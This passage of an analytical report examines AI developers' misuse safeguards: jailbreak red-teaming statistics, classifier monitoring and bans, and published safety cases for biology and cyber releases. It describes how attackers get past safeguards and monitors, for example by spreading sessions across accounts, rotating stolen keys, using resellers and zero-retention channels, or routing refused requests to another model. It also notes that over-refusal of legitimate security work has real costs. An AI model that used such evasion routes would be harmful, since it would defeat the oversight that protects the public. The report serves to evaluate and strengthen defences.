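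Automation also makes testing cheaper for the developer. The whole bounty campaign against the final version of Anthropic's 2026 classifiers drew 198,000 attempts, fewer than a third of the queries that AISI's program used to defeat a single system. A team that relies only on human testers will not see how its safeguards perform against as many queries as AISI's program used.

### The skills involved

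A frontier-risk team that started with capability evaluations has many biologists, chemists and security specialists who can write hard questions and recognise good answers. Red-teaming still needs them. Timm and colleagues hired two outside firms for that expertise, and Oathout and colleagues recommend that cyber experts judge whether what an agent has built is dangerous. They also advise deciding what counts as a violation before testing starts, and scoring the request separately from the answer, because refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. Judging requests is harder in cybersecurity than in most fields, since most people who ask for help with hacking tools are defenders.

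Other parts of the work need people with different skills. Inventing a new attack, as AISI did, takes research skill in adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models go wrong), which virologists don't normally have. Security testers tend to look for the weakest part of the whole system, even if the designers didn't intend to test it. In Anthropic's 2025 campaign, the weak parts included the software around the classifier and the company's own scoring method.

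Outside testers also need managing. Anthropic had to screen 800 applicants, decide on claims for payment, give feedback without revealing too much, and survey testers about their hours without tempting them to exaggerate. It relied on HackerOne for much of this. The published credits for the 2026 classifiers list two people who attacked them, one who supported the red-teaming programme, and fourteen who worked on the infrastructure for running the classifiers. Most of the labour behind a robustness figure therefore seems to go into building the system being tested.

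Statistics may be the easiest skill to overlook, because the calculations are short. But a team that forgets that the difference between one find and none can be luck will read too much into a campaign that finds nothing, and a team that averages results across testers of mixed skill will underestimate its best attackers. The team should also decide, before the campaign begins, how many hours it needs to detect a weakness of a given size. By the earlier formula, a developer that wants to rule out a rate of one universal jailbreak per 5,000 hours at 95% confidence needs about 15,000 hours without finding one, about three times as many hours as Anthropic's first campaign.

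Few people combine several of these skills, and the same small groups test many of the companies. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. AISI has also worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, and FAR.AI and AISI staff have published attacks together. Companies benefit from testers who have seen their competitors' defences, but several outside tests can all miss a method of attack that none of these groups has thought of.

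## Monitoring, enforcement and repair after release

Expert testers have found a way around almost every system they have had time to attack, so a developer would be unwise to rely only on refusals and classifiers. Under the usage-monitoring claim in OpenAI's framework, some misuse can get through as long as monitors catch the user "within an acceptable time frame". The claim therefore depends on whether the company can respond before the attacker finishes, which takes months of laboratory work for a biological weapon but can take only an afternoon for a computer intrusion.

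### From a flagged conversation to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers, because no company could have people read every conversation. The slower ones run after the model has answered, so the user doesn't have to wait for them. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic described these checks as a flowchart in which a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Cases that need judgment go to human reviewers.

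Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 case that went through every stage. A biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Reviewers opened an investigation because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the applicants appeared to be civilians. They found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with government authorities and other affected AI companies.

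Banning a user does not stop others from using the same jailbreak. Anthropic's plan was to retrain its classifiers quickly on each new jailbreak and test the updated classifiers before release. If engineers could not do this immediately, they would change the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules.

Reports to the authorities matter because a ban does not take back what the user already has. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

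### What to measure

The evidence that OpenAI suggests for a monitoring claim consists mainly of four measurements:

- Precision and recall: recall is the share of dangerous conversations that the monitors flag, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are dangerous.
- Review time: this is how long a flag waits before a person reads it and acts. OpenAI would set a target and compare it with the team's past performance.
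- Time to patch a known jailbreak: this runs from the moment the company learns of the jailbreak until it stops working.
- Success in opening accounts: red-teamers try to create a certain number of accounts without detection and record the resources they needed. The result indicates how much a ban costs the person who receives it.

The lower a classifier's precision, the more time reviewers spend on false flags. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is below 1%. At ten minutes per flag, reading each day's flags would take about 210 people working full time. If a stronger model first checks every flag, dismissing 99% of the false ones and keeping 90% of the correct ones, reviewers receive 81 dangerous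 conversations and 100 innocent ones, which four people could read in a day. The second check lowers recall from 90% to 81%, but it makes the queue short enough to act on quickly.

Time to patch leaves out the period before the company knows about the jailbreak. An attacker who tells nobody may have used it for months. The earlier calculation of residual risk allowed about eleven days of exposure a year. If the company patches a jailbreak two days after discovering it, exposure stays within that limit when discovery takes a week or less, but not when it takes a month.

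### Spreading a campaign over several accounts

In another invented example, an attacker needs 30 sessions with the model, and each session has an independent 5% chance of triggering a flag and a ban. With a single account, the chance of finishing all 30 sessions without a flag is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If the attacker splits the sessions evenly across three accounts, each account has about a 60% chance of finishing its ten sessions without a flag. The chance that no session is flagged is still 21%, but a ban now removes only the flagged account.

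| How the attacker works | Average number of the 30 sessions completed |
|---|---|
| One account, no replacement | 15 |
| Three accounts with ten sessions each, no replacement | 23 |
| A new account after every ban | 30, at a cost of about 1.6 banned accounts |

If reviewers who catch one account can trace the other two, perhaps through a shared network address, the attacker with three accounts is back to about 15 sessions. A developer can therefore gain as much from linking accounts as from a better classifier. Stopping people from returning matters even more, since the attacker in the last row still finishes even though the monitors work as well as in the first.

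Like the refusal rates discussed earlier, the 5% figure is an average, and an attacker who has found wording that the classifier misses may face almost no risk of being caught in any session. But a monitor that examines an account's whole history has more evidence after each session, so its chance of catching an attacker should rise as the attacker keeps working.

### How quickly companies caught real users

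Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Their software broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, so a classifier checking one exchange at a time had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, reaching several operations a second at its peak.

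Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, though monitoring probably protected some of the others. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers worked unnoticed. A slower attacker might have gone undetected for longer.

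The company's September 2026 report covers cases from about the previous nine months. Several involve API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model and charge the owner's account.

| Case | How long or how far the misuse ran |
|---|---|
| Criminals using a key stolen from a victim company | About three weeks |
| Political hacker using stolen keys | A month |
| Researcher planning work to adapt bird flu to mammals | Several weeks and thousands of messages, on Anthropic's weakest models |
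| Customer of a reseller, drafting a grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | A complete draft in about an hour, on Opus 5 |

The bird flu case is partly reassuring, because Anthropic says its classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models and estimates that the weaker ones gave the researcher little more than clerical help. The smallpox-family application is less reassuring, because the classifiers allowed it on the grounds that the research aimed to weaken the virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A reviewer is unlikely to step in within an hour, so monitoring can only stop what the user does after receiving this kind of help.

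Safeguard teams have the least time to respond to cyberattacks. In one intrusion in the same report, criminals used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. A review team that answers every flag within a day would meet a reasonable target for biology but could not stop a three-hour intrusion in time.

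Banned users often regained access. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and within weeks was developing it through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A lone novice would not have Alibaba's resources but could buy access from the same kind of reseller.

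### Cases that came to light by accident

The propaganda operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) left a different kind of evidence. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they worked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content.

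OpenAI learned so much because the operators also used ChatGPT to write progress reports to their superiors. Those reports shed light on campaigns that observers had not previously linked to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The bans came after some of the damage was done. An Iranian network in the same case had already used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*).

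These cases are only indirect evidence about severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it handles influence operations separately. The cases suggest that its investigators can reconstruct a complicated operation from partial traces, but not that they would find a careful weapons project in time.

### Misuse that nobody detects

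Misuse reports include only the cases a company caught, so they leave out any misuse that went undetected. A company that doubles its bans in a year may have faced twice as much misuse or caught twice as large a share of it. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases it publishes as the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones.

Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards may have driven attackers elsewhere, or the monitors may have missed those who stayed. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker.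 Nothing in the report can rule out that the monitors missed other attackers.

Reading random unflagged conversations is of limited help because dangerous ones are so rare. In the invented example with ten million conversations a day, the monitors miss 19 dangerous ones daily. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are dangerous, which would still allow up to about 3,000 a day.

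Developers can instead have red-teamers run realistic misuse through the live system and count how often the monitors catch it. This measures recall, though only for the kinds of misuse the red-teamers thought of. Developers can also make a rough check by comparing two ways of finding abusers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitors catch 40 abusers in a year, outside tips expose 10, and 4 people are on both lists. The monitors caught 4 of the 10 people the tips exposed, which suggests that they catch about 40% of abusers and that there are about 100 in all. Careless people are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too optimistic.

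A company can also search by user instead of by content. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions would probably not have flagged much of this work.

### Data retention and privacy

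Anthropic could make that search only if it still had records. Some customers use AI services under zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Classifiers can still block an answer as the model writes it, but nobody can review earlier conversations or reconstruct a campaign afterwards. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its users' content. Its developers did their own work through other accounts, which seems to be how investigators learned so much about them. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

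By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In September, it listed data retention, along with checks on users and their institutions, among the measures it considers necessary for offering advanced biology capabilities safely.

Monitoring mostly intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, 100 of the 181 conversations that reach human reviewers each day are innocent, even after the second check. Companies also have good reasons to object to a supplier storing their confidential work, since stored records can leak. Monitoring can even expose people who never chose to use the monitored model. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. As a result, its investigators saw private material from those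 customers, including working login credentials for several large Chinese companies.

Deleting records after a fixed period limits the exposure, but it helps patient attackers. Under a 30-day limit, someone who held one session a week would never have more than five on record. Keeping only flagged conversations protects more people, but it removes the context that would help a reviewer recognise a project split into harmless-looking pieces. Splitting sometimes works. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into smaller sessions.

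### Other companies' platforms

When people reach a model through another company's service, the developer may not know who they are. The account behind the smallpox-family application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Monitoring the whole account mixes their projects together. A ban cuts off every customer, but each can go to another reseller. Misuse through a stolen key appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. The political hacker in the table rotated among several stolen keys to blend into their owners' traffic.

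Suppose a fifth of a model's traffic runs through channels that its slower monitors cannot examine. If their recall is 81% on the rest, it is about 65% overall. But that average overstates how well they catch attackers, who can choose a channel where recall is zero. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore state what its monitors can examine on each route to the model. Anthropic's former criterion on third-party environments required something similar.

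Attackers can also split their work across different companies' models, and then no single company can link the pieces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

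The chikungunya platform automated this division. Its developers used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic's monitoring would then record fewer dangerous requests, although the researchers were still getting help. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies it knew were affected, but only after finishing its investigation.

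## The first decisions on biological misuse safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without first showing that the model was too weak to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs, and in August with GPT-5. Both companies therefore had to argue that their safeguards were sufficient, and published part of that argument.

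Both companies applied the stronger protections as a precaution because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous. These decisions were easier than the ones the frameworks had anticipated, because a flaw in the safeguards would matter only if the model also turned out to be capable enough to cause harm.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model was far enough below the CBRN threshold to need no extra protection. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided then to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model whether or not that model turned out to need them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not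 come near the threshold.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had finished assessing the model, and reserved the right to return to its ordinary protections if the stronger ones proved unnecessary. As its policy required, Anthropic also confirmed that the model did not need the next level up, ASL-4.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, presents the case that the safeguards suffice. Anthropic interpreted the standard, "robust to persistent attempts", as requiring it to find the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon and to place "significant obstacles" in those paths. It set no numerical target because there are no real-world statistics from which to estimate the risk. It acknowledged stricter readings that would require it to guard against unlikely routes as well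 or stop every attempt, but rejected them as disproportionate.

Anthropic reasons that when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and that ending this situation would remove the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. This is a reasonable priority, but it is a looser test than the red-teaming criterion, under which realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get help consistently. A safeguard could be a significant obstacle and still fail against someone with enough time.

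### The evidence for each criterion

An appendix to the safeguards report matches the evidence to the seven criteria. The table lists what Anthropic published for each criterion and what an outside reader would still need.

| Criterion | Published | Withheld or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A summary: novices who need dozens of answers over weeks or months | The threat models themselves |
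| Defence in depth | The layers: refusal training, classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring, bounties, watching for leaked jailbreaks | A test of all the layers together |
| Red-teaming | Results from people attacking earlier classifiers, and automated tests of the release version | Hours spent attacking the release version, and the number of successes |
| Rapid remediation | An experiment in retraining classifiers, with timings | Timings for real incidents |
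| Monitoring | A list of changes to watch for | Numerical triggers for most of them |
| Trusted users | The grounds for vetting: legitimacy, compliance record, security | Evidence that vetting protects as well as the classifiers do |
| Third-party environments | A short summary in the companion report | The full account, for confidentiality reasons |

The best evidence from human attackers came from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50, and the last answer alone took each of them at least three hours. AISI counted one fully successful attack in the same challenge, presumably by a stricter test. As in Anthropic's earlier campaign, the testers got feedback on their answers, this time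 from an automated grader.

However, the system Anthropic deployed differed from the one it tested in the challenge. The classifiers around Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They were also smaller than the tested ones, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic conceded that the deployed version might therefore be less robust than the results suggest.

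It tried to close the gap with automated tests of the release version. On about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, the classifiers blocked 99.7%. On a set of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, they blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. These tests support the claim that the new classifiers are no worse against old attacks, but they don't measure how long a person who adapts to the new system would need to beat it.

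Anthropic also had people attack the release version, through its bounty and by other means, and found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information. Most gave much poorer answers than an unguarded model, though this varied. Anthropic had a fix for each one, but did not publish how many there were or how long they took to find.

### How much a successful jailbreak gives away

Anthropic's argument depends partly on jailbreaks making the model less useful. In the public challenge, answers that passed scored on average about 70% as high as the helpful-only model's across all eight questions. That probably understates what the testers could have achieved, because they moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model's (4.8 against 4.4).

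Anthropic measured the effect more directly in a small trial. It asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the safeguarded model did no better than the internet-only group, and the group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both.

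The experiment is unusually relevant because it measures the help that remains after the safeguards have failed. The third group even had an extra day to make up for technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the trial could have failed to detect a moderate benefit over the internet. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

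### The risks Anthropic accepted

Anthropic listed seven ways someone might still get sustained help. It considered the most important to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find online. The others are discovering a jailbreak oneself, buying one, abusing a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's weights, using weights that someone else has stolen and shared, and asking questions that look harmless. Anthropic called each of these unlikely, usually citing an obstacle, but did not estimate probabilities.

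For the first threat, it expected good public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. The limit in the earlier hypothetical example was much lower, at eleven days a year, but that example assumed a far more useful jailbreak.

The safety of the figure depends on whether attackers need advice throughout a project or can collect all their answers in a day. Anthropic assumed they need it throughout, but acknowledged that it was not confident about how likely the shorter attack was. It left such attacks out of its main analysis and said its protection against them was weaker.

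The evidence on repairing safeguards is more encouraging. Anthropic trained a new classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a red-teaming campaign and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, and false alarms on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Because both halves came from the same campaign, the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attack would, and Anthropic found that the method worked less well on unfamiliar attacks.

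Anthropic was also relying on its bounty to uncover jailbreaks. It calculated that the top reward, $26,000 for 50 hours' work, comes to $520 an hour. In the public challenge, however, nearly everyone who got past the first question failed to finish.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made its first decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, because earlier models had been close to the threshold and small improvements can add up to a large one.

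*Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised this precaution, the detail of the card and the amount of outside testing. The card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI withheld partly because publishing it could help attackers.

OpenAI's threat model is broader than Anthropic's in that it includes experts. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but its advisers also worried about experts who might use the model to create, modify and deploy known pathogens, so the company designed its safeguards for both. It sorted biological requests into three groups. The model should always refuse to help with weapons, should never give detailed practical help with high-risk work that has legitimate uses, and may provide general explanations.

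A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology. It found 96% of them in testing, and those it misses never reach the next check. A reasoning model then sorts answers into the three groups and determines whether the user may see them. On a deliberately difficult test set, this model caught 84% of the dangerous content.

The trained model itself gave a safe response to 88% of the hardest prompts that biosafety experts wrote. If the model and the second monitor failed independently, about 2% of such prompts would get past both. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since OpenAI measured the two on different prompts and their failures may be correlated.

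OpenAI had 16 people with relevant doctorates attack an early version of the whole ChatGPT agent system. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. In 40 hours of testing, FAR.AI found three weaknesses that defeated some but not all of the safeguard layers. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested similarly, but warned that the protection relied heavily on one kind of monitoring.

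AISI found the most attacks, including seven universal ones that also worked on early versions of the product. It tested over four rounds and had information that attackers lack, such as the policy text and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing, but AISI had not yet tested it when OpenAI published the system card.

At the time, ailabwatch pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent* that nobody knew how hard it would be to find new weaknesses once OpenAI had fixed the known ones. Testers had found seven attacks in four rounds, which is a reason to expect that they could find another. A final round in which they found nothing would be stronger evidence than a longer list of repairs.

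### The novice test

OpenAI also tried to measure how much the safeguarded product could help a novice. Contractors with technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one using ordinary internet resources and the other using those resources plus ChatGPT agent. The questions were about producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin.

| Subject | Average score without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
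|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are fairly good evidence that the model did not have an effect that large, but they do not rule out a smaller benefit, especially on the first subject.

The study gives less support to OpenAI's use of it. One of the remaining risks in the card is that a user might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions and combine them. OpenAI judged this risk low because the novices in the study had gained little. But those novices had only an hour, and the concern is about people who keep going for weeks.

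The quiz also excluded people with some experience, who may matter more. Seven biosafety experts spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that had no refusal training. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory skills. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a different reason for the High rating. OpenAI applied it mainly so that its staff would be ready for later, stronger updates. In SecureBio's tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5 performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier o3, which the company had not treated as High.

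GPT-5 was also the first model with this rating that outside developers could build into their own products. OpenAI does not know who uses those products, so it introduced a code that lets developers tell their users apart and lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the rest. OpenAI also began screening the model's answers to customers whose data it does not retain.

OpenAI reported more outside testing for GPT-5 than for ChatGPT agent. More than 400 people spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 across all subjects, but the hours OpenAI itemised for attacks on the biological safeguards were a small part of that total.

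| Testers | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs hired by OpenAI | 16 people; 16 of 179 submissions above the risk thresholds | 19 people, about 380 hours; 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours; three partial weaknesses | 80 hours; several partial weaknesses and one possible full bypass with much poorer answers |
| AISI | Seven universal attacks, all patched | Several attacks on the model's own refusals; one past every layer, with a patch under way |
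| Gray Swan's public platform | None reported | 28,367 attempts; 277 high-quality reports |

OpenAI says the monitor would have stopped most of these attacks. It checked 60 of the Gray Swan reports, ten from each of six kinds of attack, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. If the 58 results were independent, the monitor's true failure rate on such attacks would be unlikely to exceed about 5%. But attacks of the same kind probably succeed or fail together. If each kind is counted as a single test, six tests with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

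The AISI result matters more than these counts. OpenAI published the GPT-5 card before it had patched one attack that defeated every layer of safeguards. It argued that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually lost their account. So for at least one known weakness, the claim that users cannot get dangerous help was false at launch, and OpenAI's case depended on enforcement. Its framework permits this, but the company did not publish how many attempts reviewers would need to see before banning someone or how quickly they would act. In the only enforcement test in the two cards, reviewers banned all the red-teamers who were active over two days during the ChatGPT agent campaign.

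GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI reprinted the earlier test results instead of running the tests again. The attack that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards therefore probably exposed a weakness in ChatGPT agent too, at least in its monitors.

Both cards list four remaining risks: unclear boundaries in OpenAI's policy, slow accumulation of harmless-looking answers, dependence on the behavior of future trusted-access partners, and previously unknown universal jailbreaks. The ChatGPT agent card added that forbidden material might appear briefly on screen before the system blocked it, and the GPT-5 card added the difficulty of telling developers from their users. OpenAI considered each risk "sufficiently minimized". The passage on FAR.AI's findings refers readers to this list for any unfixed weaknesses, but the list doesn't describe a specific one.

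### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind's evaluators set an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level, so that a model should reach the threshold before it becomes dangerous. In an August 2025 model card, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company had not concluded that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level.

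Only the level itself calls for a safety case. At the alert threshold, the company has to assess how close the model is and plan a response. It described safeguards against CBRN misuse but did not publish figures comparable to the others' for red-team hours or successful attacks. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had not reached the level either. The model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but it was generally not new or complete enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources.

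At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's public case still rested mainly on the argument that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, with safeguards as a second line of defence. Anthropic and OpenAI could have made a similar case, since they were unsure whether their own models had crossed the capability thresholds. Because they treated the thresholds as crossed, they had the harder job of defending their safeguards in public, which makes their system cards easier to criticise.

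Of the three companies, Anthropic gave the fullest argument, explaining how it interpreted its standard and listing threats it guarded against less well. OpenAI gave the most useful account of outside testing, because it named the testers and reported a bypass it had not yet fixed. Because none of the companies estimated how much risk remained, readers can't compare the safety of their products, only how open each company was.

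### The 2026 releases

Anthropic now labels models CB-1 if they could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if they could help create novel ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3 of its policy. *Section 1*, hugobowne's summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic judged its protections against known weapons sufficient and the catastrophic risk very low.

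The CB-1 rating has since become routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities. So does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model fell short of CB-2.

Anthropic again assigned CB-1, not CB-2, to Claude Opus 5.5 in the model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Those weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

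So Anthropic relies on safeguards for known weapons but still relies on the model's lack of capability for novel ones. The argument about novel weapons depends partly on the May 2026 change to the threshold. Evidence that a model cannot replace a world-leading specialist is now enough, whereas February's wording would have required Anthropic to show that the model did not significantly help a team that already has such specialists.

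In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released alongside the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. That doubt matters more with each release, because a model that crossed CB-2 unnoticed would be released with safeguards that Anthropic had justified mainly against less capable attackers.

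### Whether the published evidence has grown

Anthropic publishes more pages than it used to. Its whole safeguards report for Opus 4 was 25 pages. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the part on misaligned models alone is about 60 pages, and a separate section covers what the company redacts. OpenAI's cards are shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, mentions targeted biology red-teaming before release and the company's strongest safeguards so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found it "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7.

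Page counts are a poor measure of evidence about safeguards. Much of the added material is about misaligned models, and version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains the seven criteria the company used to make its case for Opus 4. When a new model reuses an older one's safeguards, readers also have to trace the evidence through earlier documents, as with GPT-5's monitors. At least for Anthropic, the argument for any single release has become harder to check even as the record has grown.

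In 2025, results from outside testers appeared mostly as short summaries in the developers' cards. By the end of 2026, AISI, FAR.AI and SecureBio were all publishing their own tests of several companies' safeguards, which lets readers compare products and see failures that a developer might have left out.

Outside testing also covers the period after release, when safeguards can change substantially. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking legitimate users, and the model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the old classifiers blocked 10,000 conversations a day and 20 of them were dangerous, an 85% cut could unblock 8,500 legitimate conversations and still stop all 20 dangerous ones, or it could let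 several of the dangerous ones through. Only a new test of the changed classifiers could show which had happened.

SecureBio has begun to test regularly which biology questions AI models will answer. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 expert-written prompts sorted into three levels: topics that developers should restrict for almost everyone, risky topics suitable for verified researchers, and ordinary biology. Over a month of testing models from ten developers, most results barely changed. But in early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. These tests can detect a change in a developer's safeguards, but they don't measure how long the safeguards would now hold against a determined attacker.

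## Cyber misuse, vetted access and the first Critical rating

Developers can list fairly clearly what a model should not tell a novice about biological weapons, but they can't do the same for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask for the same help. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. That person may plan to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it.

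### Why blocking by topic costs more

A classifier that refuses questions about making a biological virus spread more easily inconveniences fairly few scientists. But security staff routinely write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to find out whether the flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

Suppose 10,000 people a month ask for a working exploit for a newly published flaw, and 100 of them are attackers. Blocking all of these requests turns away 99 defenders for every attacker. A better classifier won't improve that ratio if attackers word their requests as defenders do, because nothing in the text then distinguishes the two groups. About 1% of the requests it allows will also come from attackers. To do better, the developer needs information that isn't in the request, such as the account's past activity, who owns the target, or who the user is.

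Refusing to help defenders also harms security, since a flaw that nobody could investigate may go unfixed. OpenAI conceded in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

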